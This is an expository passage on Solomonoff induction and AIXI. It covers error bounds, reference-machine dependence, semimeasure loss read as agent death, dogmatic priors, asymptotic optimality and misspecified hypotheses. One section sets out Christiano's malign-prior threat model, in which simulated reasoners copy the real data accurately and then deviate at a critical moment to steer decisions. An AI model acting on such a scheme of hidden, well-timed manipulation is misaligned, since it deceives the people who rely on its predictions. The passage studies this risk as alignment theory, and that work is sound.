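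*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes another definition of $M$, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor. In this definition, $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with $x$ when its program is a sequence of coin tosses. No program can compute $M$ exactly, so $M$ serves as an ideal against which to compare practical predictors.

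### The error bound

The sum that defines $M$ includes a term for the true source, so $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)}{M(x_1\ldots x_n)} \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The left side is a sum of one term per bit. On average, each term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities for that bit and the predicted ones, which is at least twice the squared error in the probability of a 1. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$, the total expected squared error therefore satisfies

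$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu) \approx 0.35\,K(\mu).$$

The bound is finite for an infinite sequence, so the errors must tend to zero. The bound holds for any computable $\mu$, however the bits depend on one another.

The longer the source's program, the longer the guarantee takes to become useful. For a 100-bit program, the total squared error is at most 35, and on average at most about 3,500 predictions are off by more than 0.1. For a million-bit program, these limits are 347,000 and about 35 million. Always giving a probability of one half has a squared error of at most 1/4 per bit, so the bound improves on this only after 139 bits for the shorter program and 1.39 million bits for the longer one.

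Hutter also bounds the loss from decisions based on $M$. Suppose a predictor that knows the source guesses 100,000 bits and makes 10,000 mistakes on average. With a 100-bit source, guessing by $M$ leads to at most 12,493 mistakes. With a million-bit source, the bound is 1.6 million, which is vacuous because it exceeds the number of guesses. A better prior would not help much, since Hutter reports that errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ are unavoidable for most sources.

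The bound covers only the total error, so it doesn't determine when the errors occur. After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ assigns probability $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, to the next bit being 0. This probability is unusually high when $n$ has a short description. If each 1 records a sunrise, $M$ therefore assigns a higher probability to the sun not rising after $2^{20}$ sunrises than after a nearby number of sunrises that has no pattern.

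### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x)+c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The constant $c$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ run programs written for $V$. It does not depend on the data, so its influence fades as the sequence grows. But early on it can determine the prediction, because $c$ extra bits can reduce a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of $2^c$.

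Even a constant of one bit can matter. Let $V$ read the first bit of its program. If that bit is 0, $V$ outputs twenty 0s and then 1s forever. If it is 1, $V$ runs the rest of the program as $U$ would. Every program for $U$ therefore works on $V$ with a 1 added at the front. Suppose that when coin tosses supply the program, $U$ begins its output with twenty 0s with probability 0.1. For $V$ this probability is 0.55, and 0.5 of it comes from the sequence that switches to 1s. After twenty 0s, the predictor based on $V$ therefore predicts a 1 with probability at least 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If a 0 follows instead, the two predictors agree from then on.

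Hutter replies that the constant has a reasonable size for natural universal computers, by which he means about 100 bits, or perhaps even $2^{30}$. A constant of $2^{30}$ bits would add 372 million to the bound on squared error. There is also no agreed definition of a natural computer, so for short sequences the prior still depends on which computer somebody chooses.

### Probabilities that sum to less than one

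A program may output a few bits and then run forever without producing another. Suppose that, among the programs that fit the data so far, those that output 0 next have 0.5 of the weight, those that output 1 have 0.3, and those that output nothing more have 0.2. The probabilities of the next bit then add up to only 0.8. A function whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 in this way is called a semimeasure, and the missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can identify all programs that will stop producing output, so the predictor cannot exclude them in advance.

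*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability mass as the agent's chance of death. The agent dies if the environment returns no observation or reward, because it can then never act again. The paper proves that a reward-maximizing agent values death exactly as it values receiving zero reward forever.

Whether the agent seeks or avoids death then depends on the range of rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best available outcome, so the agent seeks it. The subtraction would make no difference if the probabilities summed to 1.

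Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true chance is. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a safe environment and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After surviving 50 steps, it gives the dangerous environment a weight of only 0.5 per cent, even if it is in that environment. This happens because the agent can't observe anything after dying, so all its evidence comes from survival. It may still assign a high chance of death to actions it has not taken.

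Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing mass tends to match a real chance of death. They propose to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every probability distribution obtained by sharing out the missing mass among the possible continuations. For a nonnegative utility $u$, they compute its value under a semimeasure $\nu$ with a Choquet integral,

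$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db,$$

which equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. In the example with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, let a 0 be worth 3 and a 1 be worth 1. The missing 0.2 goes to the worse outcome, so the value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If the missing mass meant death with a value of 0, the value would be 1.8.

The Choquet integral recovers the standard value function of universal artificial intelligence when there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and 0 is among them. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, just as death does. Without a reward of 0, the best policy can depend on whether the missing mass means death or ignorance. In an environment from Wyeth and Hutter's paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward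 at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the missing mass means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, and the value of always taking action 2 is 4/3.

A Choquet integral cannot represent every utility that the death interpretation allows, because it always values an interrupted history by its worst continuation. When rewards lie between −1 and 0, for example, death stops the losses, while the worst continuation brings −1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. Solomonoff's solution was to normalize the probabilities, rescaling them at each step so that they sum to 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375.

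### A rule for every other bit

The error bound requires a computable source, but $M$ can sometimes predict well when the source is incomputable. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is an incomputable number. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Laplace's rule assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next toss. This estimate converges to the coin's bias, whatever that bias is. Laplace's rule is a computable source in the mixture, so the total logarithmic loss of $M$ exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant.

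A harder case is a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon predict the even bits. The obvious hypothesis treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, so its probability for the data halves at every odd bit. Other programs may predict the odd bits better and gain weight, even if they get some even bits wrong.

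Classification has the same structure, with images of characters in the odd positions and their labels in the even positions. A simple rule may connect image to label even if no computable distribution describes which images arrive.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, prove that the normalized predictor learns rules that may predict only some of the bits in a sequence. Such a rule must be computable and, for every string, either predict the next bit or abstain. If it predicts infinitely often on a given sequence and is never wrong, the normalized probability of the correct bit tends to 1 at the points where the rule predicts.

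The proof compares programs that continue with the correct bit $b$ with programs that continue with the wrong one. A program's first mistake can be detected from the rule, so its output can stop there. The mistaken programs then behave like self-delimiting programs for one finite string, the data so far followed by the wrong bit. Changing the last bit of a string changes the total weight of its self-delimiting programs by at most a constant factor. As the string grows, the weight of its self-delimiting programs becomes a vanishing fraction of the weight of all programs whose output begins with the string. The total weight of the mistaken programs therefore becomes negligible relative to that of the correct ones.

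Without normalization, the probability of the correct bit need not tend to 1. Lattimore and colleagues construct a counterexample from strings after which nearly all the mass is missing. For a given number $n$, an algorithm computes better and better lower estimates of $M$. Whenever the estimated mass of one next bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, the algorithm appends the opposite bit. Each step uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of the mass, so the process ends at some string $z$, and neither continuation of $z$ has mass above $2^{-n}$. The algorithm needs only $n$ to produce $z$, so $z$ itself has mass of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, which is far greater than $2^{-n}$ for large $n$. Joining suitable strings of this kind and writing every bit twice gives a sequence that obeys the copying rule, but a substantial share of the mass is missing at infinitely many even positions.

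On this sequence, $M$ still eventually assigns the correct even bit far more probability than the wrong one, so guessing the more likely bit would be right from some point on. The failure matters only when the probability itself needs to approach 1, and the sequence that causes it is highly artificial.

The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it does not cover a rule that holds only 90 per cent of the time. Lattimore and colleagues left both extensions open. In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), Kosoy gives the same kind of sequence as a reason to use sets of distributions. A hypothesis that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses is false if a third of them are 1s, but a set of distributions can leave their frequency unspecified.

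### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the universal prior may give most of its weight to programs that simulate intelligent beings who are trying to influence the prediction. A short program can simulate a vast universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes. The program does not have to describe the beings, because they arise from the universe's laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of the argument, adds that beings with preferences would tend to expand their influence until they controlled much of their universe.

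Such a program also needs a rule for turning events in its universe into output. For example, the rule might report the state of one cell at regular intervals. The intended hypothesis, which simulates our universe, needs an output rule too. If the data come from a camera, the rule has to pick out that camera from everything else in the universe, which may take many bits. Christiano argues that the simulated beings could work out which output rules are simplest and write messages where those rules would read them. Their message might then have a shorter description than the camera's data.

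The simulated beings would also need a motive. If people in another universe use the universal prior for important decisions, whoever controls its predictions can influence those decisions. The beings could estimate which data such people would see, reproduce it accurately, and then deviate from it at a critical moment. Christiano thinks that even a weak motive could be enough. If a civilization makes the attempt with 1 per cent probability, this adds only about 7 bits to the description.

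Suppose the intended hypothesis takes 500 bits to describe and the manipulative hypotheses together have the weight of a single 480-bit program. They then have about a million times as much weight as the intended hypothesis. Evidence cannot change this ratio while all of these hypotheses make the same predictions. When the manipulative hypotheses switch to a false prediction, $M$ gives it a probability of about 0.999999.

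The error bound still holds. For a deterministic sequence with a 500-bit program, the amounts by which $M$'s probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1 add up to at most 347. Manipulators can therefore cause only a limited number of errors, and a hypothesis that predicted the wrong bit with certainty loses all its weight. But manipulators can choose when to cause an error, and a single false prediction may be enough for their purpose.

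One objection is that the simulated beings cannot observe how their universe produces output. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* considers a computer with 80 output instructions, each of which may write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Specifying one of the $3^{80}$ possible combinations takes about 127 bits. Since the instructions have no effect on the simulated universe, intelligence does not help the beings guess the combination. The objection also holds that rational beings would not spend resources on such a blind guess.

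Christiano replies in the discussion of that post that the beings can write to many plausible channels at once, for example by controlling the highest-energy events in their universe. They can ignore the many rules that produce only noise, and they don't have to guess one particular rule. He adds that an ordinary camera has no privileged connection to the output either. He accepts that the camera has some advantage because it exists earlier in history, when there are fewer other things to read, but he considers this effect small.

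Another reply is that a prior influenced in this way would not be mistaken. If the universal prior is a sound guide to belief, and it gives high probability to being in such a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously. The post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly withdraws this defense. It accepts that Solomonoff induction has no built-in preference for worlds in which someone is computing its predictions. The simulated beings, however, can concentrate on worlds where someone uses the universal prior, which gives them an advantage over hypotheses that lack this information.

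*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that the reasoning does not depend much on Solomonoff induction. If so, choosing another prior would not by itself remove the problem. For the universal prior, the dispute is about whether the manipulators or the camera has the shorter description. Neither side has calculated these lengths, and the answer may depend on the choice of universal computer.

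## AIXI and the dependence of optimality on the prior

A poor choice of universal computer causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, but it can cause an agent unlimited losses. An agent's actions determine what it observes, so a bad prior can keep it from making the observations that would correct that prior. This problem affects AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction to agents. Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but whether it is depends on the definition of optimality.

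### AIXI's formula

For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program $p$ that, given the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$, makes the universal computer $U$ output the observations and rewards $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. A program of $\ell(p)$ bits contributes $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The observations and rewards before step $t$ are already fixed, so AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that output different ones.

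The bracket is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the agent's life. The sums to its left average over what the environment may return, and each maximum picks the best action given everything observed up to that point. AIXI therefore plans for what it will know later. Suppose two steps remain and two programs fit the record. Under a 10-bit program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, while a 12-bit program swaps these rewards. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI goes left and expects a reward of 0.8 from that step. If it receives 0, it goes right on the last step. Its expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

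For an agent that lives forever, a discounted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI as a policy that maximizes $V_\xi^\pi$, where $\xi$ is the universal mixture of all computable environments.

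### Best on average

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

These are the weights of the universal prior, so the score equals $V_\xi^\pi$, the expected reward under that prior. AIXI maximizes this quantity by definition, so no agent can score higher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents still earn more reward in some environments.

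No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because some computable environments always give reward 1 and others always give 0. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, which is the maximum, by storing AIXI's responses in a table. With $\gamma=0.99$, a table for the first 459 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's.

AIXI is optimal when policies are scored by its own prior, but another prior can reverse the ranking. Any version of AIXI that always makes the same choice between equally good actions has a fixed first action. A second prior can give weight 0.99 to an environment where that action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, and the remaining 0.01 to the original mixture. Under the second prior, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

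### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality avoids this problem because it uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

No policy $\pi'$ can improve on a different policy $\pi$ in this way. The two must choose different actions after some history. In an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise, $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that ignores its observations and repeats one action forever.

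Hutter also proposed balanced Pareto optimality, which lets gains in some environments compensate for losses in others. A policy $\pi$ meets this standard if, for every rival $\pi'$,

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\big(V_\nu^\pi-V_\nu^{\pi'}\big)\ge 0.$$

This is the same as having the highest Legg-Hutter score under the weights $w$. The standard is no longer trivial, but it again depends on the prior.

### The dogmatic prior

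Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy a designer chooses. Let $\pi$ be a computable policy and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. Let $\rho$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever once it does anything else. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi.$$

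The prior is still universal because every computable environment has positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic because the threat of permanent zero reward makes the agent conform to $\pi$ as if to an ideology.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. On this path $\rho$ and $\xi$ give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. If the agent continues with $\pi$, both components predict the same reward, and the expected value is $V_\xi^\pi$. If it deviates, $\rho$ gives it nothing and $\xi$ can give it at most 1:

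$$V_{\xi'}(\text{deviate})\le\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon.$$

Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal choice whenever $V_\xi^\pi>\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent values any deviation at 0.0099 or less. If it expects a value of 0.3 from $\pi$, it keeps following $\pi$ even if a deviation would in fact bring reward 1 forever.

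Only a deviation could distinguish $\rho$ from $\xi$, and the agent never deviates, so the odds in favor of $\rho$ remain 100 to 1 even after a billion steps.

Of the two slot machines, one pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. If $\pi$ always plays the worse machine, AIXI does the same and earns 0.4 less per round on average than it would on the better one. A long losing streak could make it abandon $\pi$. If it estimated the machine's payout by Laplace's rule, its expected reward would fall to 0.01 after 98 losses in a row from the start, which has a probability of about $7\times10^{-16}$. In a prediction task, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

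The Legg-Hutter score is as arbitrary as the universal prior that defines it. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different universal prior. Conversely, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

Leike points out that even under a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth. It learns what happens when it follows $\pi$, but may never learn what would happen if it followed another policy.

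### Forced exploration

One remedy is for the designers to override the agent's choices for a time and make it try other actions. This works for the prior above because environment $\rho$ gives zero probability to any reward after a deviation, so a single such reward refutes it.

A slight change to the prior makes the remedy fail. Let $\rho_n$ punish only deviations after step $n$. During the first $n$ steps, it makes the same predictions as $\xi$ whatever the agent does. Exploring for $n$ steps therefore leaves its weight unchanged, and the inequality applies again from step $n+1$. The delay can be long, because even a number like a million has a short description, which lowers the prior weight only slightly.

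For any fixed prior, the combined weight of all hypotheses that delay punishment beyond step $n$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. A long enough exploration period can therefore remove this kind of dogma, provided the agent survives it. Leike considers an agent that seeks information until some step and then switches to the Bayes-optimal policy. It should switch once that policy's value is close enough to the optimum in the true environment, but an agent that does not know the true environment cannot check this.

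A responsible designer would never test certain actions, such as those that might destroy the agent, so the agent can judge them only by its prior.

Forced exploration is unnecessary in some narrower classes, such as ergodic MDPs with finitely many states. Every state in these MDPs keeps recurring whatever the agent does, so no action can lead to reward 0 forever if reward was available before. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy for this class approaches the optimal value if its effective horizon grows without bound. The agent can then explore everything again from the beginning at any time and lose little, because this takes up a vanishing share of its horizon. With a bounded horizon, relearning still takes up a significant share, and a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class.

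### A more natural computer

Another reply is that nobody would choose a universal computer that produces such a prior. One could turn this into a rule by requiring that the chosen computer and an ordinary reference computer can each run the other's programs with only a few extra bits.

This rule excludes a bad prior from Leike and Hutter's paper, the indifference prior, which makes every policy optimal for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps. The computer that defines the prior reads the first $m$ bits of its program and reverses the agent's action at each step where the bit is 1. Every combination of these bits has the same weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. But programs for an ordinary computer need $m$ extra bits on this one, or 1,000 extra bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, so a limit below that rules out the prior.

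The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the computer that produces it needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary computer's programs. To run that computer's programs, the ordinary computer needs a description of itself, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which can be short if $\pi$ is simple. Seven more bits add only about 2.4 to the bound on Solomonoff induction's total squared error, but they can determine AIXI's behavior forever.

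The rule also doesn't specify which reference computer to use. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one by weighting each computer according to how easily others imitate it. This would require a stationary distribution, one that doesn't change when the weighting is repeated, but none exists.

Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of prior irrelevant in the limit, but accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Records of many different policies would rule out the hypothesis that every deviation from one of them is punished, but not the hypothesis that the punishment starts after the records end. Somebody also has to decide which sources are interesting.

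### Approaching the optimum

Asymptotic optimality is a criterion for agents that doesn't depend on a prior. It requires the gap $V_\mu^*-V_\mu^\pi$ between the best attainable value and the agent's own to vanish over time, in one of three senses. Strong optimality requires the gap to converge to 0 with probability 1. Optimality in mean allows large gaps to recur if their probability tends to 0, and weak optimality allows them to recur if the fraction of time they take up tends to 0. The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

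Besides Thompson sampling, two agents meet one of these standards in very large classes. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp acts like a Bayes-optimal agent except when it could gain more than a set amount of information, and then explores for a whole effective horizon. In 2019 Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced an agent that explores at random, and more often the more it expects to learn. The conditions attached to each result explain why they do not contradict the impossibility theorems:

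| Policy | Environments | Discounting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, including AIXI | All computable ones | Any computable kind | Fails all three versions |
| Bayes-optimal | Ergodic finite-state MDPs | Horizon grows without bound | Strong |
| Any deterministic policy | All computable ones | Any computable kind | Strong is impossible |
| Any deterministic policy | All computable ones | Horizon grows in proportion to time | Weak is impossible |
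| BayesExp | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than time | Weak |
| Thompson sampling, randomized | Any countable class | Any kind | In mean, but not strong |
| Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, randomized | All with computable probabilities | Bounded horizon | Strong |

Orseau's proof that AIXI fails uses an environment with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads to no reward for nearly the whole effective horizon. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. Whenever it explored, its true value would be close to zero, and so would its estimate, since AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy. But the true environment is deterministic and observations never contradict it, so its weight never falls below its original value. If that weight is one in a million, AIXI can always expect at least 1/2,000,000 from playing safe, and its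 estimate cannot fall below that. AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some point.

From that point on, another computable environment can give a reward of 1 for the exploratory action at every step. AIXI never learns this, so its value stays 1/2 below the optimum. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The argument works for every prior that gives the environments positive weight, so basing the prior on a more natural computer would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal.

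An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, since the environment may change after it stops. A deterministic policy explores at definite times and takes the full loss each time, so its value keeps falling below the optimal value. A randomized policy can explore with a small probability at each step, which keeps the expected loss small while ensuring that it explores infinitely often.

The effective horizon matters because a single exploration may have to last that long. Suppose the reward at step $t$ has weight $1/t^2$. At step 1,000, about half the remaining weight lies beyond step 2,000. If the agent explored without reward for the next 1,000 steps, it would have earned nothing in half of its first 2,000 steps. If this kept happening at later steps, with explorations that lasted as long as the effective horizon, the average gap could not vanish.

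Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it keeps acting on each sampled environment for a while before sampling again. Leike gives an example in which a reward may follow two exploratory actions in a row. After the first, turning back would be better in the true environment, but the agent continues. With $\gamma=0.5$, it loses at least 0.125 in value each time. This happens infinitely often, although its probability at any given step tends to zero.

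An agent can also meet an asymptotic standard and still have a much higher average regret than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose there are 1,001 arms, and the first gives a reward of 0.999 each round. One of the others, all equally likely, gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the Bayes-optimal agent always plays the first arm and has a regret of 1. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500. The best arm gives only 0.001 more per round than the first, so 1,000 rounds are too few to make up for the search.

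### Optimality without a model of the environment

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all maintain a set of possible environments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which does not. They describe it as the first model-free agent proved to be asymptotically optimal in general environments, up to a small error.

AIQI predicts the total discounted reward it will receive over the next $H$ steps if it takes a given action now and then continues as usual. It makes this prediction with a Bayesian mixture of predictors, rounding the total to one of $M$ levels. With probability $\tau$ it chooses an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted total. Since each total becomes known only $H$ steps later, AIQI uses $N$ mixtures in rotation. Each mixture receives a total only every $N$ steps, by which time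 the earlier totals it needs are complete.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the settings can be chosen so that the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit, with probability 1. The theorem assumes geometric discounting but extends to discount weights that fall faster. It covers every environment for which the mixtures contain the correct predictor of AIQI's rewards. This grain-of-truth condition is self-referential because the rewards depend on AIQI's policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's settings are at least 10,000 levels, a horizon of 917 steps and an average of at most one random choice per 10,000 steps.

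Earlier theorems do not rule this result out. The impossibility theorem for deterministic policies does not apply because AIQI is randomized, and AIQI's gap need only fall to $\varepsilon$, not to zero. The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions converge to the true values of its actions, so changing a single action eventually brings almost no improvement. A better policy might still differ at many steps, so the proof adds up the possible improvements over $L$ steps. Later steps contribute at most $\gamma^L$, which is small when $L$ is large.

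The same technique applies to Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. This agent models both the environment and its own policy, and picks the action with the highest value under the two models. The original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on strong assumptions about the agent's predictions for actions it does not take. Kim and Lee remove these assumptions by adding random exploration at rate $\tau$. Their proof still requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy. The final gap from optimality depends on $\tau$, so this too is optimality up to $\varepsilon$.

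AIXI can learn to act optimally from a history generated by another policy, if that policy explores enough for some agent to do so. AIQI lacks this strength. It may instead learn the value of each action on the assumption that the other policy will make all later choices, so an action may look poor only because that policy would not use the opportunity it creates.

### Performance by a given time

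Asymptotic optimality concerns only the limit, so no finite number of steps affects it. An agent that does nothing for the first $10^{100}$ steps and then starts Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal in mean. But if it discounts with $\gamma=0.99$, all the steps after the first 2,000 together carry only about two billionths of the total weight at the start, and the period the guarantee covers carries far less.

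In the class of all computable environments, there is also no common deadline by which an agent becomes close to optimal in every environment. In one environment, a second action never pays. For every step $k$, another environment is identical until step $k$, when that action starts to pay 1. An agent that does well in the first environment must eventually try the second action only rarely. For any late enough deadline $k$, the agent is therefore far from optimal at step $k$ in the environment that changes at that step.

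AIQI's random exploration can take a very long time to find a better policy. Suppose there are two actions and AIQI can discover a better policy only by taking ten steps in a row that it currently considers inferior. With one random choice per 10,000 steps, the probability that it takes those ten steps from a given starting point is about $10^{-43}$. This probability is positive, which is enough for a theorem about the limit. Leike would prefer regret bounds or PAC rates, which hold after a finite number of steps, but these are impossible in such general classes without further assumptions.

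## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Thompson sampling and BayesExp are guaranteed to approach the optimum only if the true environment belongs to their hypothesis class, and an agent usually cannot check whether it does. If all its hypotheses are false, the agent still updates its beliefs and acts on them. How badly it performs then depends on the data and the decisions it has to make.

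### The nearest false hypothesis

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, and the hypotheses $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are both false. After $n$ observations, the posterior odds between them are

$$\frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\nu_1(x_t)}{\nu_2(x_t)}\approx\frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)}\,e^{\,n\left(\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\nu_2)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\nu_1)\right)}.$$

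The exponent grows in proportion to $n$. If one hypothesis in a finite class has a smaller KL divergence (relative entropy) from the truth than all the others, its posterior weight therefore approaches one. Robert Berk proved a version for infinite classes in 1966, under regularity conditions, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later showed how fast the posterior concentrates.

The nearest hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions, because relative entropy doesn't depend on the losses that errors cause. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 each day, and the agent considers only the probabilities 0.01 and 0.4. Their divergences from the truth are 0.14 and 0.23. If the agent starts with even odds, then after 100 days with ten breakdowns the odds are about 3,600 to 1 in favor of 0.01. A breakdown costs 20, and insurance against it costs 1 a day. The agent expects to lose only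 0.2 a day without insurance, so it doesn't buy any, but its true expected loss is 2 a day. It would have bought insurance if it had believed the probability was 0.4, although that hypothesis is further from the truth.

If the agent's actions determine what it observes, they also determine which hypothesis is nearest. This is how the agent that assumed payout rates of 0.7 and 0.3 could get stuck on the worse machine when the machines in fact paid 0.8 and 0.6. Whichever machine it keeps playing, the evidence favours the hypothesis that this is the 0.7 machine. On the worse machine, that hypothesis has a divergence of 0.02 and the opposite hypothesis has one of 0.19, while on the better machine the figures are 0.03 and 0.53.

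### A coin with longer and longer runs

The posterior may never settle if the observations are not independent. It does settle in an example from Gelb's post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), which uses Laplace's rule. The rule treats coin tosses as independent and all biases as equally likely beforehand. If heads and tails alternate, its probability for heads converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation that a single bias allows.

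Now suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Laplace's rule then assigns these probabilities at the end of each run:

| Run just ended | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability of the same outcome again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 0.647 |
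| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 0.667 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 0.662 |
| 64 heads | 85 | 42 | 0.667 |

The run lengths keep the probability near 2/3. If the latest run has $2^k$ tosses, earlier runs of the same outcome add a quarter as many, a sixteenth as many and so on, for a total of about $\tfrac43\cdot 2^k$. There have been about $2\cdot 2^k$ tosses in total, so the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that does not occur in the next run.

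After the 64 heads, the next 128 tosses are all tails, and the rule favors heads for the first 43 of them. The rule is wrong for about a third of every run, and each run is twice as long as the last, so each correction also takes about twice as long. Over the first 20 runs, which contain 1,048,575 tosses, someone who always guesses the outcome the rule favors makes about 350,000 mistakes, while someone who repeats the previous outcome makes 19 after the first toss.

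### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

A policy with low regret throughout a broad class can still fail to behave sensibly outside it. Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. In an equivalent version, action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0, so there is never a reason to play Y. Each round, the agent also observes a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on the reward. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, in which the observation depends at most on the current action.

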